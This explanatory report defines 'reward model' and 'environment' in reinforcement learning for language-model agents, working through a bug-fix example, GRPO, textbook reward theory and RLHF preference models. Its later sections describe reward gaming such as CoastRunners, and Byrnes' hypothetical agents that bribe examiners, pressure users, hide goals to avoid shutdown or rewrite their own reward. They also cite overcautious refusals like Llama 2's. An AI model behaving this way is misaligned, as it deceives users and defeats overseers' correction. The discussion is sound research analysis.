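# What "reward model" and "RL environment" mean in the training of language model agents

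## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training procedure then adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed the method on board games, robots and control problems. AI companies now also use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text.

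Different groups use "reward model" and "environment" to mean different things. In textbooks, the environment is everything outside the learner, including the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a preference reward model, a network that predicts which reply people would choose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, a program that checks the output. Companies that sell training material use "environment" for a package of tasks, tools and a grader. The training procedure is much the same in all these cases, and a single task is enough to show it.

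### A bug to fix

A coding agent, for example, is a language model that can run commands on a computer. It starts with a copy of a software repository and a user's complaint that the function that reads dates crashes on an empty string when it should return nothing. The agent searches the files, edits some code, perhaps runs it, and finally issues a submit command. A program then runs hidden tests on the edited repository, and the result decides the score.

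The date bug is invented, but the task format is standard and goes back to *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from real bug reports and code changes in 12 Python projects. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on tasks of this kind. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the benchmark, from 11% to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%.

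*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of tests used to grade a repair. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and check that the repair doesn't break it. Suppose the date task has two fail-to-pass tests and 38 pass-to-pass tests. The usual score is 1 if all 40 pass and 0 otherwise.

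The meanings of the two disputed terms are not obvious in this task. "Environment" could mean the computer that runs the commands, that computer plus the tests, or the whole bundle, including the bug report. "Reward model" could mean the tests or a trained network added to judge the patch, or the term may not apply to this task.

### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. The two interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent finds the environment in some state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and the environment is in a new state $S_{t+1}$. This change of state is a transition. A single function describes everything the environment can do:

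$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}$$

This function gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The states, actions, rewards and this function make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

One complete run from a starting state to an end is an episode. People who train language models usually say "rollout". The return is the total reward still to come:

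$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Many applications discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, though language model training often leaves this out. In Golubev and colleagues' set-up, every reward before the last step is zero, so the return from any point in an attempt is the test result at the end.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. In the bug-fix task the policy is the language model itself. Once there is a policy, one can ask how well things are going at a given point. The value function is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy carries on from there, and the action-value function is the same quantity after a particular first action:

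$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The advantage is the action value minus the state value, $A(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$. Lambert's *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on RLHF, describes it as the benefit of an action relative to the average action in that state.

Suppose the current model, starting from the bug report, ends up passing the tests 25% of the time. The value of the starting state is then 0.25. Suppose also that when its first command opens the file containing the date function, it goes on to pass 40% of the time. That command has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15, but its reward is still zero because no test has run yet. Value depends on the policy as well as the task, so the starting state would have a higher value for a stronger model, even with the same bug and tests.

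The agent sees only what its commands print, while the full state of the bug-fix task includes the file system, the source code and any running processes. Golubev and colleagues therefore use a partially observable MDP, in which the policy chooses each action based on the history of commands and outputs. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) defines the state as that history, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. This is valid because the agent has nothing else to act on, and the effects of anything hidden can be treated as randomness in the next output.

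### What counts as one action

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. An MDP must specify what counts as one action, and researchers have used at least three different units.

The smallest unit that can count as an action is a single token. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines each new token as an action and the next state as the existing text plus that token. When the model produces the token that ends its turn, the software runs any tool call in that turn and also adds the result to the state.

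RLHF usually treats the whole reply as one action. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt is the starting state, and the episode ends after the reply receives a single score, with no transition to another state. Older literature calls this a bandit problem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a degenerate, single-step MDP and contrasts it with the training of agents, which runs over many steps under partial observation.

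Agent training often uses an intermediate unit of action, a stretch of text that ends in a tool call. *Let It Flow* (2025) argues for this unit because the vast majority of tokens have no effect outside the model. A file changes or an output comes back only when a command is complete. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a tool call as one action, with a reward that is nonzero only at the end of the rollout.

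These are descriptions of the same model writing the same text. The probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $a_k$ the command's $k$-th token. So the choice of unit does not alter how likely the model is to write anything. It does alter where a reward or a value can attach. A one-action episode has a single place for a score. An attempt with thirty commands has thirty, and at the level of tokens there may be thousands, so somebody has to decide where the number goes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts each turn's reward on the token that closes the turn and gives every other token zero.

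### One training step with numbers

A score of 1 means little without an expected score to compare it with. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, estimates the expected score with a second network, which learns the value function alongside the policy and is typically about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it drops the second network. Instead, it runs the model several times on the same task and uses the average score as the expected score, or baseline.

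In one training step on the date bug, the current model might make eight separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the repository. If the tests pass on two of them, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, and the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each passing attempt 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing attempt 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the eight values sum to zero.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. For scores of 0 and 1 there is a simple formula, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put at the centre of their analysis. With $k$ passes among $G$ rollouts,

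$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} = \frac{\sqrt{2 \times 6}}{8} \approx 0.433$$

and the scaled advantages come to about +1.73 and −0.58.

Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's number. The update raises the probability of tokens in the two passing attempts and lowers it in the six failing ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the model wrote it. With the common limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 on that batch does not improve the training objective further. Many versions also penalize drift away from the starting model. The updated model then generates the next batch of attempts. Verma (2026) notes in *What Broke & Why* that generating these attempts takes up most of the time.

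GRPO's number estimates the textbook advantage for the attempt as a whole. The group mean of 0.25 estimates the value of the starting state, and each rollout's score is a single sample of what can follow from that state. If a rollout opens the right file but then makes a wrong edit, both commands get −0.25. Training over many groups partly corrects this, because opening the right file is more common among rollouts that pass, but the signal for any one command is noisy.

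The division by $\sigma$ is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops it, objecting that it weights questions by how hard they are for the model. Dividing shifts weight towards tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. By the formulas of Bay and Yearick, a group with one pass in eight produces an update about 66% as large as that of an evenly split group with the division, and about 44% as large without it, other things being equal.

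If all eight attempts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. A model that passes a quarter of the time will produce such a group about one time in ten, and a model that passes 5% of the time will do so about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task. The usual remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with both passes and failures.

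Partial credit is another possible solution, but it needs care. In the date task, if the reward were the fraction of tests passed, an agent that submitted the repository unchanged would score 38 out of 40, or 0.95, while an agent that fixed the bug but broke three old tests would score 0.925. Xu and colleagues found that training collapsed when they used the raw fraction as the reward. Their own scheme gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass and credits good intermediate versions of the code. A model trained with it scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against 34.6% with the all-or-nothing reward.

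### Three things called ground truth

Every score in these examples stands in for something else, which people call "ground truth", though they do not always mean the same thing by that term.

Writers may use "reward" to mean what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto say that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In the date bug example, the maintainers want date handling that works, including on inputs nobody thought to mention.

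In RLHF, the closest thing to ground truth is a human label. A person reads two replies and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and the preference reward model learns to predict these labels. For example, a reviewer could label two patches for the date bug this way, and might well prefer the tidier patch without noticing that it breaks something.

In RLVR, "ground truth" usually refers to a stored reference. *DAPO* calls the stored answer to each mathematics problem the "ground-truth answer" and gives a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) uses 1 and 0. For code, the reference is a test suite or a patch that a programmer wrote earlier. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes running the tests as the most faithful reward for bug repair.

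A single patch can meet one of the three standards and fail another. One that handles the empty string but still crashes on a string of spaces may pass all 40 tests and satisfy the reviewer, yet fix only part of the maintainers' problem. The stored reference can also cause a correct patch to be scored as wrong. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 tasks, each with a test suite and what they call a "ground-truth solution patch", and kept 7,249. They removed some tasks for size or unclear descriptions, and others because their tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. They also removed tasks whose tests relied on particular names that an agent would have had to guess. On those tasks, a patch that fixed everything described in the bug report could still score zero.

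## The textbook view: the environment supplies the reward

In textbook reinforcement learning, the score defines the task, so giving a correct patch a zero is not a grading error, even though it looks like one. Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that rewards determine which events are good and which are bad, and that the agent's only objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

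In the date bug task, the best policy is therefore the one that most often passes all 40 hidden tests. If a test calls a helper function by a name that the bug report never mentions, guessing that name is part of the task. A patch that passes all 40 tests but crashes on a string of spaces is still a perfect solution. The problem itself contains no other standard by which the reward could be wrong, though a maintainer may well be right that it is the wrong problem to pose.

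Sutton and Barto call values secondary to rewards because values are predictions of reward. The agent's estimate of a value can be wrong, while the reward of 0 or 1 at the end is not an estimate. For example, a value estimate of 0.40 just after the agent opens the right file is too high if the agent goes on to pass only 30% of the time.

The textbook also places the reward computation outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's body or an animal's brain, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

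### One number for every goal

This account rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. If that is true, the same algorithm can be used for any goal, and the designer's job is to choose the reward. Researchers have rewarded a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can.

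The same goal can be expressed with different rewards. In pole balancing, a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. The reward can be +1 for every step the pole stays up, so the return is the number of steps $K$ before it falls. It can also be zero until the pole falls and −1 when it does, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$, so the return is about $-\gamma^K$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the return is about −0.60 for a fall after 10 steps and about −0.006 for a fall after 100 steps. Under both rewards, the agent maximizes its return by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

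A reward that looks reasonable can also specify the wrong goal. One of the book's exercises describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping a maze and zero at all other times, with no discounting, and that shows no improvement however long it trains. Escaping after 20 steps and escaping after 2,000 both give a return of 1, the maximum possible, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster. A reward of −1 per step would give returns of −20 and −2,000, so training would favor faster escapes.

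Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) took this view further in *Reward is enough*. They argued that maximizing even a simple reward in a rich enough environment requires so many abilities that this one objective may include most or all of the goals of intelligence.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among three assumptions they think the field makes too easily. They build on a 2023 analysis by Bowling and colleagues of when the hypothesis is true. In that analysis, a goal is a ranking of possible outcomes, and a reward function captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order. A reward that depends only on the current step can do this if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how the ranking treats delay.

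The axioms exclude some goals that people have. The completeness axiom requires that, for every pair of outcomes, either one is preferred or the two are ranked equally. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as happiness and justice, have no common scale. Anyone who agrees cannot write both values into one reward function without first inventing relative weights for them.

Independence, another of the axioms, rules out some common attitudes to risk. The economist Maurice Allais devised the classic example. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Let $u$ be the number that a reward function assigns to each result, in millions. The first choice requires

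$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed, so no reward function produces both choices. One can call those people irrational and keep the axiom. But a designer who shares their attitude, and wants an agent to act on it, can't express it in a reward of this kind.

Abel and colleagues grant that the hypothesis has been very productive, and they do not want the field to give up rewards. They ask designers to know what they lose when they write a goal as one number. For the date bug the loss is small, since "all tests pass" is easy to express. The loss would matter more if the maintainers also wanted tidy code but had not decided how much tidiness would justify a slightly higher risk of breaking something.

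### A reward model that the environment can correct

In the textbook setting, a "reward model" is the part of an agent's learned model of its environment that predicts the reward. The full model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the next reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses the full model to plan, trying out actions in it before taking them in the world.

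Dyna-Q, a small program that Sutton and Barto use to teach the idea, shows how the pieces fit. The agent has to find its way through a maze in which every move pays zero except a move into the goal, which pays +1. It keeps an estimate $Q(S,A)$ of how much discounted reward will follow from taking action $A$ in square $S$ and acting well afterwards. After each real move it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\right]$$

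Here $R$ is the reward the agent has just received, $S'$ is the square it has reached, $\alpha$ is the step size (0.1 in this experiment), and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.95). The agent then records in a table that action $A$ in square $S$ led to $S'$ and a reward of $R$. Finally, it picks some earlier moves at random and repeats the same adjustment for each, taking $R$ and $S'$ from the table instead of from the maze.

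The first time the agent reaches the goal, its estimate for the final move rises from 0 to 0.1, and every other estimate stays at zero. If the agent replays that move from the table, the estimate rises to 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19. Replaying the move before it then raises that earlier move's estimate to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.19, or about 0.018. Replays can therefore update the estimates for earlier moves while the agent stays in one place. All versions of the agent needed about 1,700 steps to find the goal in the first episode. After that, an agent with no replays took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, one with five replays per move took about five episodes, and one with 50 took about three.

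The table can be wrong, and the book describes two experiments in which it was. In one, the short route to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The agent kept trying the old route and received no reward for a while, then corrected its table and found the new route. In the other, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old route stayed open. The agent never found the shortcut, because its table showed a wall there and it had no reason to check when it planned from that table.

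The two outcomes differ because the model's errors run in opposite directions. When the model predicts more reward than the environment gives, the agent tries to collect it and discovers the error, but when the model predicts too little, the agent stays away and the error can last indefinitely. An improved version, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the predicted reward of any move the agent has not tried for a long time, and it found the shortcut. The bonus is used only in planning and is not part of the reward the maze gives.

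In this usage, the reward model predicts the environment's reward, and each real step can check the prediction. For the date bug, such a model would predict whether a patch will pass the tests before they run, and running them would show whether the prediction was right. The preference reward model in RLHF instead supplies the score that training tries to increase, and no later reward shows when that score is too high.

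### People wrote the rewards

Someone has to build the reward into the environment. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, finds that people wrote the rewards in each of the well-known systems it examines. In Cart Pole, the standard software version of pole balancing, the reward is a piece of code that the task's designers included with the simulated physics. Even in Go, where the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, researchers had to choose a version of the rules that gives every finished board a computable score, because players do not fully agree on when a game is over and who has won.

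OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, learned from a weighted sum of many signals in the game. People who knew the game well chose the signals and weights at the start, and the team later adjusted them a handful of times. The team also trained an agent on winning and losing alone, a reward that matched the goal exactly. In the account that Mathewson quotes, this agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a time partway through, so the team used the weighted sum as a proxy for winning.

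Sony's researchers had to change the reward while training an agent to race against champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo. At first they rewarded progress around the track and penalized leaving it, hitting walls or losing grip. The agent learned to stay behind fast opponents, since following them earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a crash. The researchers then added a reward for overtaking. The cautious agent had done nothing wrong by the textbook definition, but the researchers were judging it by a standard outside the reward, which was whether it won races.

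Sometimes a designer uses an existing score as the reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI researchers used the game's score as the reward in an experiment they described in 2016. The agent found that it could score highly by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly while the boat was on fire, without finishing the race. The score was a fair measure of how well people raced because they assumed they were supposed to race, but as a training reward it defined a different task.

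Late in their book, Sutton and Barto describe reward design as an informal search by trial and error, in which the designer watches the agent, judges it by the criteria that the reward was supposed to express, and tries again. For tasks in which reward is rare, they advise leaving the reward alone and giving the agent a rough first guess at the value function, which experience will later correct. A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change what the agent is learning to do, as a bad addition to the reward would.

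Practitioners often do the opposite. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a user study in which 11 people designed rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. On average, they rated their experience with reward design at 5 or above on a scale of 1 to 7. Ten of them chose dense rewards, which give feedback throughout the attempt, over sparse ones. The study had a small sample and used one simple task, but its result fits the Dota and Gran Turismo cases.

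AI agents can now do some of this work. In *ROOT* (2026), reasoning agents write reward functions for simulated bodies, observe the resulting behaviour and revise the code. A model that analyses video provides feedback during the search, and a separate panel scores the behaviour at the end, so even here a high reward doesn't count as proof of good behaviour.

Mathewson sees one clear advantage in keeping the reward in the environment, because researchers can compare many agents against a single "ground-truth definition" of success. "Ground truth" here means a fixed standard, which need not be what the designer wanted. Mathewson also notes that "we do not program the world," so the approach depends on people building an environment, such as Cart Pole, and writing the reward into it.

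### Rewards from the world instead of from judges

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the world already contains plenty of rewards. They criticize what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that an agent trained this way meets an "impenetrable ceiling" because it can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They want grounded rewards, which measure the effects of actions: exam results for a language tutor, tensile strength for an agent that designs materials, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

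A grounded reward can still come from a person. If an agent suggests a cake recipe, an expert's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement, while a report from someone who ate the cake is grounded. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a patch for the date bug is prejudging it, while a user who reports a week later that the crashes have stopped gives a grounded reward. The hidden tests fall somewhere in between, because they run the code and check its real effects, but someone decided in advance which effects to check.

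A single measurement rarely covers what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output one number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of learning from measurements. This differs somewhat from the textbook view, because the reward function is now a trained network that can be wrong about what the user wants. The essay also uses the older, model-based idea of giving the agent a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, including the reward.

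An environment can provide many measurements without providing a useful one. *Echo* (2026), which is about learning from the use of deployed agents, starts from the observation that in open-world work an agent gets no automatic signal of whether a change it made met the real aim of the task. An agent that edits a document can see that the text changed, but it can't tell from the document whether the edit was any good.

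Byrnes (2025) raises a harder objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Steven Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but disputes that their rewards would make such a system do what people want. If "steps taken" means steps recorded by a wearable tracker, an agent could raise the number by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. All of these signals come from the environment, but the agent can still produce them in the wrong way.

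Byrnes thinks the adaptive network does not help, because it can only choose among combinations of signals, and every combination would lead a capable agent to do something terrible. Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". The argument depends on every option being bad, which Byrnes supports with examples and a challenge to write down a counterexample, but does not prove. Silver and Sutton describe the scheme in a few paragraphs and call it one approach that may work. Their best reply is that feedback would correct the agent as soon as people became unhappy. That works only while the agent cannot control the feedback, and they don't explain how to keep it from doing so.

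Designers already correct an agent by watching how it behaves after training, switching it off, changing the reward and training again, as Sony did with its racing agent. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will keep working for some time. It would stop working with an agent that could plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its goal until nobody could switch it off.

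Even with a perfect reward function, an agent could choose a bad plan, because it chooses plans by its estimate of future reward and receives the actual reward only afterwards. Byrnes also calls that estimate a "learned reward model"; in this report's terms, it is a value function. In the maze, Dyna-Q could walk to a closed route, earn nothing and revise its estimates with little harm done. If an agent wrongly estimates that it would do well to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes only after it has done so. Byrnes thinks that a reward function and training set-up that avoid these problems probably exist, but that nobody yet has a plan for one.

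## The preference view: a reward model predicts what people would choose

In RLHF, "reward model" usually means a preference reward model. It learns from people's choices between pairs of results, so nobody has to write the reward function by hand.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that later work on language models adapted. An agent practised in a simulator or a video game. Now and then the software showed a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better one. The software fitted a reward function, in the form of a neural network, to these choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest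 behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the tasks' own reward functions.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their proposal, a reward model learns what to achieve from a person's feedback, and an agent separately learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The person judges outcomes without having to work out which actions caused them. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They deliberately left open whose preferences the model should learn.

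*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example replies, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and a network with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings. Finally, PPO trained the language model to write replies that this network scored higher.

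Ouyang and colleagues call the last stage a "bandit environment", since each episode is a single reply. The reward model is part of this environment, which is where the textbook says the reward belongs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes the reward model as part of the environment, but a part that developers can train themselves.

### How a choice becomes a score

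The standard training method uses a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A network can output any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network output $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

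$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. They then adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, this means minimizing the loss

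$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reviewer compares two patches for the date bug, and the network gives patch A a score of 1.2 and patch B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the reviewer prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the reviewer chooses A, and about 1.31 if the reviewer chooses B. The less expected choice also produces a stronger training signal. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 if the reviewer chooses A, which widens the gap between the scores, and 0.73 if the reviewer chooses B, which narrows it.

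If we add 5 to both scores, they become 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. No set of comparisons can show which pair of scores is right. Since people compare replies to the same prompt, the network could even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss, so a patch that scores 6.2 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.2. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example replies averaged zero.

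The output is a relative score, not an amount of reward. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring reply, but it doesn't show how much better that reply is. If every reviewer prefers the patch with neater spacing, the network learns a large gap, even if nobody cares much about spacing. According to Lambert's textbook, Meta added a term to the loss for Llama 2 to account for how strongly labelers preferred a reply, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements with scale.

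The reward model's lack of a fixed zero point does no harm when each episode is a single reply. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the same advantages as 6.2 and 5.2. In a task with many steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change what the agent should do.

### Aims that people can recognize but not write down

The best argument for learning a reward from comparisons is that for many aims nobody knows how to write the reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It isn't clear what formula over joint angles and speeds would produce a backflip, but anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like one. They used comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than numerical ratings.

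Human judgement sometimes worked better than an existing formula. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright. The robot learned more from their choices than from artificial choices based on the task's own reward, which already included a simple bonus for staying upright.

Most requests to a chatbot resemble the backflip more than a game with a score. A request for a short story, for example, has no answer key. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labelers also supplied the training data, so this result partly shows that the model learned their preferences. But labelers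 who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

A program can check whether a patch for the date bug stops the crash. It is harder to write a program that checks whether the patch is easy to read and fits the project's style, but an experienced reviewer can quickly compare two patches on those points.

### What the labels have to show

A reward model of this kind is useful only if the labels carry the right information, which requires people's preferences to fit on one scale. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this idea through philosophy, economics and control theory. It lists the premises that RLHF inherited, including that preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher score means better behaviour. In control problems, the same action in the same state is supposed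 to always get the same reward, but people's preferences change over time. Some economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of reviewers prefer patch A to B because it is tidier, two thirds prefer B to C because it is faster, and two thirds prefer C to A because it is safer. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three patches the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of reviewers agreed on each one.

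Labelers also have to stand in for the people who will use the system. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company chose those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Labelers could not see how a customer planned to use a reply. To save money, the researchers usually assigned each comparison to only one labeler. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group rather than to human values in general.

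InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to give hedged replies higher scores.

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons that they held out of training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. Labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. If labelers judge independently, a model that always picked the more popular reply would match a single labeler on between 73% and 84% of pairs. The figure would be 73% if labelers split evenly on some pairs and agreed completely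 on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. So 72.4% could be close to the best possible result, or more than ten points below it.

Even a model at that limit might train a bad policy. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this problem objective mismatch, a term borrowed from model-based reinforcement learning, where a more accurate model of the environment does not always earn the agent more reward. In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to agree with labels, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then test the policy on benchmarks and with users. Improvement on one of these three measures does not guarantee improvement on the others. Lambert and Calandra write that the assumed link between the reward model's score and later evaluations "is not proven".

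One reason for a mismatch is that held-out comparisons resemble the training data, while the policy can move towards replies that were rare in it. Suppose a reward model judges ordinary patches well but overrates patches that silently ignore every error they catch. If only one held-out pair in a thousand contains such a patch, the flaw barely affects accuracy, but a policy trained on the model's scores will soon learn to write such patches often.

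Lambert and Calandra's best-known example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill (stop) a running Linux process. They also cite chatbots' long-windedness, repeated phrases and needless hedging, and attribute such habits to reward models that score unhelpful phrases too highly. The examples fit that explanation, but Lambert and Calandra are arguing for a position and do not measure how strongly reward-model scores are related to user benefit.

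### An advantage mistaken for a reward

The Bradley-Terry formula turns choices into scores but doesn't specify what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues treated a clip's score as the sum of the rewards for its steps, so people tend to choose the clip with the larger total. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people more often judge how good the agent's decisions were.

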